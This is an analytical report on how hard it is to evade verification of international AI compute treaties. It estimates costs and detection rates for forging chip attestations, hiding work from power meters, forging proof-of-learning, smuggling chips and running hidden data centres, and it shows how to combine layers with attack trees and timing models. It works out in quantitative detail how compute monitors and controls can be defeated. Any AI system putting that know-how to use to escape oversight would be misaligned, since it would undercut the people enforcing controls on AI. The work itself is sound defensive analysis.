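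The energy per operation varies, so a verifier who sees only the total must accept any amount that an honest run could have used. In one common 16-bit number format, measurements ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the data. If the declared work used less than the measured total, the difference could have powered hidden operations, which used as little as 0.51 picojoules each in an 8-bit format.

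Two limits apply to the hidden work. There has to be enough unexplained energy to power it, and enough free time on the chip to run it. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. As a share of the same capacity, the hidden work cannot exceed the smaller of

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − *h*)

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and the 2 comes from 8-bit operations running twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The evader does best at *h* = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16. So in the worst case, the meter could miss more hidden operations than the chip could perform if it did only 16-bit work.

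This is an upper bound that real workloads may never reach. In their demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. The same share of a 10,000-chip cluster would equal 4,100 chips, but they studied single chips and do not claim that the result extends to a whole facility. The hidden operations were also the least energy-intensive kind and did no useful training.

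Additional checks lower the bound. It falls to 34% if the verifier can rerun the declared work and also knows the chip's clock speed, to 7.1% if the hidden work has to resemble a real language model, and to 5.9% with a tighter estimate of idle power. But Kimpson and colleagues note that verifiers currently cannot observe the clock speed, and rerunning the work barely helps without it.

Here the evader gives up declared work rather than losing speed to a disguise. In the demonstration that hid 41%, the declared work used only about 22% of the chip's capacity. An operator that reports its expensive chips as nearly four-fifths idle is likely to be questioned about it.

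### Proofs of training

The power meter calculation assumes that the declared work really happened, which a proof of training is supposed to establish. The best-known scheme is *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one copy to the next, and checks that the result is close enough to the developer's. The verifier can't require an exact match, because the same training gives slightly different results on different hardware.

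Jia and colleagues defined security as requiring that a forged proof take at least as much computation as honest training. This definition is attractive because a verifier doesn't need to know what chips or engineers cost. If forging a proof takes as much computation as honest training, an evader has no reason to forge one.

Later attacks undermined the evidence that the scheme met this definition. In 2022 Zhang, Liu and colleagues forged proofs for less than the cost of honest training, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. The following year a team that included Jia found, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, that some of the earlier attacks were hard to reproduce or worked only against weak settings of the scheme. But the team also produced forgeries that worked across different settings, at a fraction of the earlier cost. They showed that proving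 such a scheme secure would require solving open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn.

Jia and colleagues were mainly concerned with thieves who claim to have trained a stolen model. A treaty evader would instead use a forged proof to account for chips that were doing other work. Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 chips spent a month on a permitted training run, and forging the proof takes 10% of that computation. The other 90% is then free for prohibited work. A verifier therefore needs to know the computation required for forgery as a fraction of the computation required for honest training. One minus that fraction is the share of the declared computation that the proof fails to account for.

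Later proposals are more cautious about what such proofs can do. Baker and colleagues list testing for data and code designed to fool partial reruns as an open research problem. Ansari classes proof of training as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but lacks a working prototype suitable for a treaty. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that rerunning saved stretches of training takes little compute but gives statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees.

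Cryptographic proofs would be much harder to forge, but they shift the burden to honest developers. Gloria Z notes that proving which model produced an output, without revealing the model, slows inference by several orders of magnitude. A proof can also be sound without establishing what the verifier needs to know. Kimpson and colleagues cite 2026 work in which a "hollow" model passed such proofs using few resources. Even a perfect proof that the declared run took place does not rule out a second run on other chips.

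### Undeclared computing

An evader that never declares its chips avoids attestation, meters and proofs altogether, and its main expenses are hardware, premises and secrecy.

Smuggling gives some idea of what it would cost to buy chips without officials knowing. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips were selling there for about 50% more than in the United States. The quantities smuggled were large enough for a serious project. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. At a 50% premium on a $30,000 chip, 10,000 chips would cost an extra $150 million.

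That premium is a market price under export controls, so it is only a guess at what evaders would pay under a treaty, and it could be too low or too high. If both countries registered every chip at the factory, fewer would reach smugglers, who could then charge more. But a government that makes its own chips could divert some, or leave some out of the first declaration, and pay no premium.

A hidden data centre just below the 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect would hold about 10,000 H100s. The chips would cost $450 million with the smuggling premium. The building, power supply and cooling would add about $120 million, assuming $12 million per megawatt based on ordinary data centres. The total would be about $570 million before electricity and staff.

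How much of this counts as the cost to evade depends on the evader's alternatives. If the evader could have done the same work openly, only the $150 million premium and the cost of secrecy are extra. If the agreement prohibits the work everywhere, the evader has to pay the whole $570 million. If the evader already owns undeclared chips, the cost is mainly for the building and the secrecy. Anyone publishing an estimate should state which case it assumes, since the figures could easily differ by a factor of four.

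Many small sites would be cheaper to hide than one large one, but not necessarily harder to find. The 131 sites in Parshall's example hold 2,096 chips, which would cost about $94 million with the premium. Parshall puts the chance of detection within two years at 95%.

The evader could pay more to put the sites inside larger businesses. On Parshall's figures, if inspectors made no extra visits in response, the chance that every site escapes detection would rise from about 5% to about 31%, so the detection probability would fall to about 69%. Nobody has published the rent for a cupboard-sized space for AI chips in a cold-storage warehouse, so this second point on the curve has no cost estimate.

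Spending more to evade one layer can also make another more likely to detect the evader. If each site runs only half the time to look normal, the evader needs 262 sites and $189 million in chips to finish on schedule. The power draw may be less suspicious, but random visits would now have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one site.

Splitting a training run across sites has its own evasion penalty, because chips in different places exchange data slowly. Ansari cites work showing that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, but that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models. The estimates above leave out both this penalty and the cost of keeping people quiet. They are guesses based on real prices, and they are weakest on the parts that matter most to an evader who has to stay hidden.

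### The figures side by side

The table lists the best figure for each layer. Detection rates appear where a cost means little without them.

| Layer | Cost type | Best figure | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation on current servers | Equipment | Under €50 (Battering RAM); under $1,000 (WireTap, TEE.fail) | Demonstrated. A ceiling on equipment only, without labour, repetition or concealment |
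| Workload monitoring, chip counters | Knowledge of the classifier; lost computing power | No measured cost; 43–87% detection of new disguises by informed evaders | Extensive tests on up to eight chips, but the claim that evasion is uneconomic is an assertion |
| Workload monitoring, probe on each chip | Lost computing power | 28–69% of training speed | Measured on one H200. Neither a floor nor a ceiling, as most disguises failed |
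| Workload monitoring, facility power meter | Extra computation | 93–267% more; at least 87% detection within a day | Simulated power data and small training experiments |
| Energy accounting with a power meter | Declared work forgone | 41% of capacity hidden in a demonstration; worst case 116% | Measured on single A100s, with hidden work that did no useful training |
| Proof-of-learning | Computation to forge a proof | Less than honest training | Demonstrated by more than one team. A ceiling, from research-scale models |
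| Controls on undeclared chips | Purchase price | About 50% above the normal price | Press report on smuggling under export controls. A guess for a treaty |
| Search for hidden sites | Chips, buildings and secrecy | About $94 million in chips for 131 small sites; about $570 million for one 10-megawatt site | Calculated from assumed prices. A guess, without the cost of silence |

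## How do costs and probabilities combine across layers?

Most proposals for AI verification use several layers, so a verifier needs to know their combined strength. Detection probabilities and costs combine by different rules. In the following invented example, an evader plans a year-long prohibited training run in declared data centres, where three layers could reveal it.

| Layer | Chance of detecting the run within a year | Cost to defeat the layer |
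|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 30% | $2 million, once |
| Workload monitoring | 50% | $300 million a year |
| On-site inspection | 40% | $20 million, once |

Defeating a layer here means reducing its detection probability to zero. The $2 million buys an exploit that forges attestations, the $300 million buys the extra chips that a disguised workload needs, and the $20 million pays for hiding equipment from inspectors.

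An evader who spends nothing has a 70% chance of escaping attestation, 50% of escaping monitoring and 60% of escaping inspection. If the layers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21%, so together they detect 79% of such runs. An evader who wants to defeat every layer must pay for all three attacks, which together cost $322 million in the first year.

Between those extremes, the evader can defeat some layers and risk detection by the rest. Forging attestations for $2 million lowers the chance of detection to 70%, and also deceiving the inspectors, for $22 million in total, lowers it to 50%. Eliminating the remaining 50% chance costs another $300 million. These combinations are the steps of an evasion curve for the whole system.

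The rules differ when the evader has a choice of routes, or when several layers share a weakness:

| Situation | Detection probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The evader must get past every layer | One minus the product of the misses, if the layers are independent | The sum of the costs |
| The evader can choose between routes | The lowest among the routes the evader can afford | The lowest among the routes that meet the evader's tolerance |
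| Several layers share a weakness | The chance that the remaining layers detect the violation | The cost of using the weakness, paid once |

### Attack trees

Security engineers track such combinations with attack trees. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) illustrates the method with a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the tree, and the branches below it are ways to reach the goal, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. At an OR node the attacker needs only one branch, so the node's cost is that of its cheapest branch. An AND node requires every branch, so their costs add. For example, to learn the combination by eavesdropping, a thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it.

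The idea has roots in safety engineering. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces it to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss published in 1991, which resemble the fault trees engineers use to analyse accidents. The survey counts more than 30 variants.

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the thief would switch to threats, which cost $60,000. Strengthening one defence raises the cost of defeating the whole system only to the cost of the next cheapest attack.

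Schneier warns that an analyst may forget an attack. Adding a forgotten route to a tree can lower the cost of reaching the goal but never raise it, because the attacker will use the new route only if it is better. So even if every individual cost is correct, the total is only an upper bound on the cost to evade. For the same reason, an incomplete tree can overstate the detection probability but not understate it.

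We can also use two measures on the same tree. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) looks for the attacks that do the most damage at each level of cost, which together form a Pareto front. If we replace damage with the chance of escaping detection, the Pareto front is the evasion curve.

### An insider and a way around

Suppose one official at the verification agency manages the register of chip keys and also schedules inspections. For a single $5 million bribe, this official will register false keys, which defeats attestation, and warn the evader before each visit, which defeats inspection. Only workload monitoring remains, so the chance of detection is 50%. Defeating workload monitoring as well brings the total cost to $305 million.

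A verifier who doesn't know about the official will still report a detection probability of 79% and a cost of $322 million. Both figures are wrong because they treat attestation and inspection as separate obstacles. The total cost is off by only about 5%, but the cost of reducing the chance of detection to 50% has fallen from $22 million to $5 million. That drop matters much more if the evader is willing to accept those odds.

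Even an analyst who knows about the official can get the cost wrong. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) shows that the usual method of working up from the bottom of the tree can count a shared step twice. Here the bribe appears under both attestation and inspection. The method adds the $2 million exploit for attestation, the $5 million bribe for inspection and $300 million for monitoring, for a total of $307 million. But the exploit is unnecessary, because the bribe already covers attestation. In the paper's example, the method doubles the true cost.

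This mistake can only make evasion look more expensive than it is. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. With half a dozen layers, however, an analyst can list all the combinations.

Now suppose the evader could instead spend $150 million on a secret data centre that none of the three layers can detect. Intelligence agencies have a 20% chance of finding it within the year. The table shows the lowest chance of detection the evader can achieve with each budget, as the verifier takes more routes into account.

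| Evader's budget | Three separate layers | With the insider | With the insider and the secret site |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| $5 million | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| $25 million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $150 million | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| $305 million | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| $322 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The secret site is the cheapest route for an evader who will accept a 20% risk, but one who will accept only 10% still has to pay $305 million. The cost to evade is therefore the cost of the cheapest route whose risk the evader will accept.

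The new route can also make evasion profitable. Suppose the evader would gain $300 million from an undetected run and lose $300 million if discovered. Bribing the official has an expected payoff of −$5 million, whether the evader then risks detection by the monitors or disguises the workload. The secret site costs $150 million and offers an 80% chance of gaining $300 million and a 20% chance of losing $300 million, so its expected payoff is +$30 million. The three layers are no weaker than before, but they no longer deter this evader once the secret site is an option.

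### How independent are the layers?

Layers can fail together even without an insider. The 79% in the example is correct if a run that escapes one layer is as likely as any other to escape the next. If attestation and inspection detected only runs that the monitors would have detected anyway, the three layers together would detect 50%. They could detect every run if each layer tended to detect what the others missed.

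Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply a formula from research on software reliability. If two detectors miss shares *Q*ᴬ and *Q*ᴮ of all attacks, the chance that both miss the next one is

*Q*ᴬ × *Q*ᴮ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose half of all evaders are clumsy and half are skilled, and that two layers each miss 20% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the skilled ones, independently within each group. Each layer misses 50% overall, so the independence rule gives a 25% chance that both miss. But both layers miss 4% of the clumsy evaders and 64% of the skilled ones, which averages to 34%, so together they detect 66% of evaders, not 75%. If the second layer instead missed 80% of the clumsy evaders and 20% of the skilled ones, both layers would miss only 16% of evaders, and together they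 would detect 84%.

Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct" for software. They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, because an average doesn't show whether two detectors miss the same types. The best pair of layers may therefore not be the two with the highest individual detection rates.

The cost to evade several layers also depends on whether they share weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites by name. Physically attacking all 13 would take close to 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all the servers had the same back door, an attacker who found it in one could enter the other 12 with almost no extra effort. In *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures*, Mell, Shook and Harang say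 that standard methods have trouble measuring layered defences because of this kind of repetition.

Baker and colleagues call their six AI verification layers "largely independent", but some of them have parts in common:

- **Chip security.** Attestation and the chip counters that Rahman and Tajdari monitor both depend on tamper-resistant hardware, so one flaw in it might let an evader defeat both.
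- **Trusted clusters.** In the designs that Baker and colleagues describe, network taps and analog sensors probably both need secure computers to analyse their data. If the two layers share those computers, an evader who corrupts them could defeat both.
- **Staff.** Whistleblower programmes and interviews may both fail if the evader uses a small team of loyal people.

Testing the layers together would give a better estimate of their combined detection rate than multiplying their separate results. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo propose doing this for security products by linking the network traffic, files and emails that belong to one attack and checking which products detect it. They can then calculate how much each product adds to the total detection rate. A verification agency could do the same with disguised training runs, but this test would not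 expose a corrupt official.

### Per chip, per site or per year?

Costs can be added only if they refer to the same violation over the same period. In the three-layer example, the evader pays for the exploit and the concealment once, but disguising the workload costs $300 million every year. Hiding a three-year run from all three layers would therefore cost $922 million, if the exploit and the concealment kept working throughout.

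The number of chips matters as much as the length of the run. If an attack has a fixed cost *F* and a marginal cost *m* per chip, using it on *n* chips costs *F* + *mn*. Compare two ways of defeating a protection on 100,000 chips:

- A software exploit costs $10 million to develop and almost nothing to reuse. The total is $10 million, or $100 per chip.
- A physical attack costs $1,000 per chip and needs no development. The total is $100 million, and someone has to tamper with a chip 100,000 times.

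The exploit costs a tenth as much as the physical attack for the whole violation, even though it costs 10,000 times as much to defeat the first chip. The two cost the same at 10,000 chips, and the physical attack is cheaper below that number.

The 100,000 interventions also give the verifier more chances to detect the evasion. If each one has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the evader, the chance that at least one does is 63%. For 50,000 chips, it would be 39%. A high marginal cost often comes with a higher detection probability because each additional intervention costs money and might be noticed.

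Reusing an exploit has its own risk. Schechter and Smith consider thieves who automate an attack and rob many organisations at once. They have to make the same assumptions about every target, and if an assumption is wrong for one target, they may be exposed and lose the loot from all of them. Similarly, if an auditor notices one badly forged attestation, the investigation could reveal the same forgery on every other chip.

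Readers can't interpret a cost to evade without its unit, such as per site or per chip per month. Suppose a monitoring device reportedly costs "$1,000 to defeat", and the evader has 100,000 chips, with eight to a server and 10,000 to a site. Defeating all the devices costs $10,000 if the figure is per site, $12.5 million if it is per server, and $100 million if it is per chip. If the evader has to pay $1,000 per chip every month, the total is $1.2 billion a year.

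Detection probabilities also need a stated time period and target. A 50% chance of detection per year becomes 87.5% over three years if the years are independent. The chance of finding one particular site is much lower than the chance of finding at least one of many, as in Parshall's example of random visits.

### Why the order matters

Neither adding costs nor multiplying miss probabilities accounts for when an alarm comes. People who protect nuclear sites have to consider timing because guards need time to reach an intruder. In the 1970s Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), a model simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. Bennett (1977) described an early version in *EASI*.

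EASI calculates the chance that guards receive an alarm while they still have time to stop the intruder. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) gives an example in which a saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground, breaks through two locked doors and reaches a vital component. A camera has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur in the open, and a sensor on each door has a 97% chance. Any alarm has a 90% chance of reaching the guards, who need about four minutes to respond.

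| Sensor | Chance that it alerts the guards | Time the saboteur still needs | Chance that the guards arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 27% | 7.6 minutes | almost 100% |
| Outer door | 87% | 3.6 minutes | 13% |
| Inner door | 87% | 0.1 minutes | almost 0% |

The usual rule for independent layers gives the guards about a 99% chance of receiving at least one alarm, but their chance of stopping the saboteur is only 35%. The excellent sensor on the inner door adds nothing to that 35%, which consists of the 27% chance that the camera alerts them plus about 8% for cases where the camera fails but the outer door's alarm comes just early enough.

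Bennett and Sasser calculate that improving the camera's detection rate to 80% would raise the chance of stopping the saboteur to 75%, and that halving the response time would raise it to 91%. The outer door's sensor triggers only after the saboteur has spent three minutes breaking the lock. By the same formula, a sensor that triggered at the start of those three minutes would also raise the chance to 91%, without faster guards or a better detection rate. A taller fence would make no difference, because the saboteur climbs it before reaching the first sensor, and delay helps the guards only after an alarm.

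EASI analyses one path at a time, so Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* advises users to identify the most critical paths. A later Sandia program, *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, searches for the path with the lowest probability of interruption. This search is the probability equivalent of finding the lowest-cost path in an attack tree.

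In AI verification, the delay is the computing that the evader still has to do when the alarm comes. The response is what the other party does about the alarm, such as demanding an inspection, going through a dispute procedure and getting the run stopped. That response starts only if people believe the alarm. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) therefore counts an intrusion as detected only if the sensor works, the alarm gets through and someone assesses it properly.

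Suppose a prohibited training run takes 90 days, monitors have an independent 1% chance of detecting it each day, and the other party needs 60 days to get it stopped. The chance of detecting the run before it ends is about 60%, but the chance of detecting it in the first 30 days, early enough to stop it, is about 26%.

Now suppose the evader disguises the run, which halves the daily chance of detection but doubles its length to 180 days. The chance of detection during the run is still about 60%, but the other party can now stop the run if the alarm comes in the first 120 days, which has a 45% chance. The disguise has therefore added to the evader's costs and made interruption more likely. If the evader had instead spent an extra 90 days secretly preparing the site before monitoring began, the delay might have cost as much, but it would have given the other party no more time to respond.

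## What changes when the evader is a state?

By the estimates above, forging attestations for 10,000 chips might cost less than $3 million, and building a hidden 10-megawatt data centre about $570 million. Few companies would risk $570 million on a secret project, but a large government could pay for either from its existing intelligence budget.

### What a state can spend

RAND's 2024 report on protecting trained AI models from theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

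| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group (the class also includes insiders) | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

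These budgets are only order-of-magnitude estimates. At the $210,000 a year that Ablon and Bogart used for an exploit developer, 100 people would cost $21 million, twice the OC4 budget. The two highest classes also have resources that a company can't easily buy, such as legal cover, access to communications networks and infrastructure built over decades. According to the definitions, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

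The United States publishes the total budgets of its two intelligence programmes and almost nothing else about them. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the national programme in fiscal year 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *ODNI Discloses $73.3B FY25 Appropriated Budget for Intelligence Program*). The military programme received $30.9 billion in fiscal year 2026 (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*).

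The requests for 2027 are higher. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requested $81.9 billion for the national programme (*DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026). The request for the military programme is $50.0 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. An OC5 operation that spent $1 billion over four years would average $250 million a year, about 0.2% of the combined $131.9 billion.

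China publishes no comparable totals. Some states have less to spend. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so one OC5 operation could cost more than that annual budget.

Very little of an intelligence budget goes on buying software flaws. The US National Security Agency (NSA) budgeted $25.1 million for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" in 2013, according to Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries*, which drew on leaked documents. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* puts prices at the time at $40,000 to $250,000 each, so the money would have bought roughly 100 to 600 exploits. It was 0.6% of the $4.3 billion in annual US spending on cyber operations, a figure from Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Budget* that includes some defence.

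Techdirt adds that the NSA developed most of the vulnerabilities it used in-house. An ODNI budget document describes some of that work, including hardware and software implants "designed to circumvent security technologies used by targets". The $25.1 million is therefore a poor guide to what the state could or would spend on attacks.

When a state does the work in-house, *C*, the cost of evasion, also depends on what the state already has. RAND warns that it is misleading to price an attack at, say, $500,000 for a browser exploit when the attacker already has the staff and infrastructure. Suppose an attack on a chip's signing key requires a $200 million laboratory and another $5 million of work. A company starting from nothing would pay $205 million, while a state that had already built the laboratory for other purposes would pay only $5 million. The verifier doesn't know which laboratories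 the state already has.

Spending on AI computing is as large as spending on intelligence. Project Stargate, an American infrastructure plan announced in 2025, is supposed to invest $500 billion over four years, or about $125 billion a year. At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion. A one-off $50 million exploit that worked on all of them would add 1.7% to that cost.

An evasion penalty would add much more. At the speed losses Gargiulo and Kulp measured, the extra chips would cost $1.2 billion to $6.8 billion, or 39% to 226% of the cluster's price, and that share doesn't fall as the project grows.

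### What a state gets without paying

A state that evades an agreement acts mostly on its own territory. RAND's analysis generally assumes that a foreign government is secretly stealing from a company, and warns that companies are much harder to protect from their own country's intelligence services. An evading government could, for example, order a domestic chipmaker to build in a flaw. Researchers have shown that altering only the chemical doping of some transistors can sabotage a chip in a way that is very hard to see even with an electron microscope.

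A party to the agreement may also be given the monitoring software, which an ordinary attacker has to steal. Two governments that distrust each other would both want to inspect the software before accepting its verdicts. Rahman and Tajdari treated an evader with detailed knowledge of the software as a disaster scenario, but inspection would give both governments that knowledge. The relevant detection rates would then be those for informed evaders, which were as low as 43%, and the cost of obtaining the classifier would be zero. The agency could still keep secret when it takes measurements and which ones it checks.

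### How the United States and China acquire exploits

*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, compares how the United States and China, the two most likely parties to an AI agreement, obtain exploits. DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about 30 people, mostly from industry and government in the United States and its closest allies, so her account of China comes largely from outside observers. She also says that her industry affiliations shaped the findings.

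The American system for buying software exploits is slow, expensive and careful. A hacker abroad who has no contacts in government usually sells through middlemen, often several in a row. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher might sell a good flaw for $100,000 and the government might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Buyers want exploits that almost never fail or leave traces, so they pay for extra testing. An interagency panel then decides whether to use each flaw or report it to the software's maker.

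China's government pays less for software flaws and obtains more of them by law. Since 2021, all software companies operating in the country, including foreign ones, have had to report the flaws they discover to the government within 48 hours. The government also gets flaws from national hacking contests. It is the dominant buyer and keeps prices low. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists a contract in which the hacking company i-Soon charged $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry.

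Chinese agencies also use each exploit more. Analysts told DeSombre Bernsen that elite teams get new flaws first and weaker teams get them once someone has discovered the attack. In early 2021, one Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's email server software two days before a researcher reported it to the company. Several other groups used it before Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, and mass attacks began the next day.

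A broker's price list is therefore a poor guide to what an attack would cost China. If a maker of monitoring software did business there, the reporting law could give the government a list of the software's flaws before the other party knew of them, so the agreement would need an exemption from that law.

However, China's low costs in espionage may not carry over to evading a treaty, because they depend partly on China not minding discovery. DeSombre Bernsen reports that Chinese managers face few real consequences when investigators trace an attack to them. A covert evader can't keep using a noisy exploit until someone notices, so it would need the reliability and stealth that make American exploits so expensive.

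### The same cost for a firm and for a state

Under the break-even formula, evasion is worthwhile if the detection probability is below (*V* − *C*)/(*V* + *S*), where *V* is the gain from an undetected violation, *C* is the cost of evasion, and *S* is the loss if the violation is discovered. Suppose a firm would gain $2 billion from a secret training run and lose $2 billion if inspectors discovered it. The break-even probability would be 50% if evasion were free and 25% if it cost $1 billion.

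If a state would gain $100 billion by evading undetected and lose $100 billion if caught, the agency again needs a 50% detection probability when evasion is free. When evasion costs $1 billion, it needs 99/200, or 49.5%. The same added cost halves the detection probability the agency needs against the firm but barely changes what it needs against the state.

A cost of *C* lowers the break-even probability by *C*/(*V* + *S*). Nobody can observe *V* or *S*, so the table uses several values.

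| Gain *V* | Loss *S* | Break-even, free evasion | *C* = $1 billion | *C* = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 50% | 25% | never pays |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% | 45% | never pays |
| $20 billion | $100 billion | 17% | 16% | 8% |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 83% | 82.5% | 75% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 50% | 49.5% | 45% |
| $100 billion | $900 billion | 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
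| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 91% | 90.8% | 90% |

In the four rows where the gain is $100 billion or more, even a $10 billion cost changes the answer by at most about eight percentage points. Different assumptions about *V* and *S* move it from 10% to 91%. A billion-dollar evasion cost makes little difference against a state that expects to gain much more than that.

When *C* is negligible, the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of *S* to *V*. For example, a state that would lose three times as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded has a break-even probability of 25%. The verifier can therefore ignore the dollar value of a lead in AI, which nobody knows how to calculate. It only has to estimate the ratio, though this still requires a judgement about another government's intentions.

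The evidence on both values is indirect. Stargate's $500 billion suggests that investors expect advanced AI to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a *V* of $100 billion is plausible. But those investors hope to sell AI openly, which a state could not do with a secret model. On *S*, the record of cyber espionage is discouraging. In 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly traced a hacking group to a Chinese military unit. According to DeSombre Bernsen, Chinese officials were shocked at first, but soon saw that exposure did little harm. The United States mostly responded to such cases by indicting people who were unlikely to travel there and sanctioning companies that did little business with the West.

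A violation of an AI agreement could cost much more than that if the other party responded by restarting its own programme. Raising *S* is also more effective in the formula than raising *C*. In the example, doubling *S* from $100 billion to $200 billion lowers the break-even probability from 49.5% to 33%. The verifier would have to raise *C* to $34 billion to get the same result through evasion costs alone.

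### Why cryptographers can ignore the budget

Cryptographers also have to protect secrets from states, and have long done so by estimating the attacker's budget. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated how long attackers ranging from hobbyists to intelligence agencies would take to find a key by trying every possibility. The times below are for a 56-bit key, the length in the American standard cipher of that period, using the fastest hardware the paper listed for each attacker.

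| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist using spare computer time | Almost none | Not feasible | 45 bits |
| Hobbyist who buys a programmable chip | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 18 months | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
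| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The agency has 750,000 times the budget of the hobbyist with a $400 chip, and its custom hardware makes far more guesses per dollar. Yet making the key 25 bits longer is enough to protect against the agency. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work, so ten bits multiply it by 1,024 and offset a budget a thousand times larger.

Lengthening the key takes the defender little extra computation. AES, the current standard cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires about 40% more computation, but it makes a brute-force search 2¹²⁸ times as long. Blaze and colleagues could recommend a length that would defeat even the richest attacker, without knowing what that attacker hoped to gain, because a long enough key makes *C* exceed any possible *V*.

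A longer key is harder to guess, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from extracting it. An AI chip's signature may be impossible to forge by brute force, yet TEE.fail extracted signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000.

It is unclear whether any AI verification layer raises the evader's cost much faster than the verifier's. Tamper-resistant chips don't appear to, because each improvement makes every chip more expensive to produce, while an attacker may need only one new method to defeat them all. Evasion penalties do better, because one classifier can make every disguised run more expensive, but a state with a thousand times the budget can pay the same percentage on a run a thousand times as large. Cryptographic proofs of computation come closest in principle, but they burden honest developers, and a proof about declared chips provides no information about hidden ones.

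Independent random checks give inspectors something like the cryptographer's advantage, but in probability rather than cost. In Parshall's example, two years of inspections leave a 5% chance that all 131 hidden sites escape detection. Doubling the number of visits roughly squares that chance, reducing it to about 0.24%. An evader who kept the same 131 sites and the same cover could not improve its odds by spending more money.

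The evader can respond to doubled inspections by using half as many sites, each twice as large. Its chance of escaping then returns to about 5%, and it needs no extra chips. The larger sites would be easier to spot by other means, and at 32 chips each they would exceed the number that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered. Someone guessing a cryptographic key has no similar option, because they must guess every extra bit however they organise the search.

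### What money can't easily buy

Even a state that can afford the attack needs people who can carry it out. RAND cites a statement by the director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, but very few people anywhere can do the hardest work. The experts DeSombre Bernsen interviewed think that thousands of people worldwide can find a new flaw and write an exploit for it, and that only a few hundred can do it well. One exploit for a widely used product can take 6 to 18 months of full-time work, which at $210,000 a year comes to $105,000 to $315,000 in labour for each engineer. Finding the engineer is therefore much harder for a state than paying the salary.

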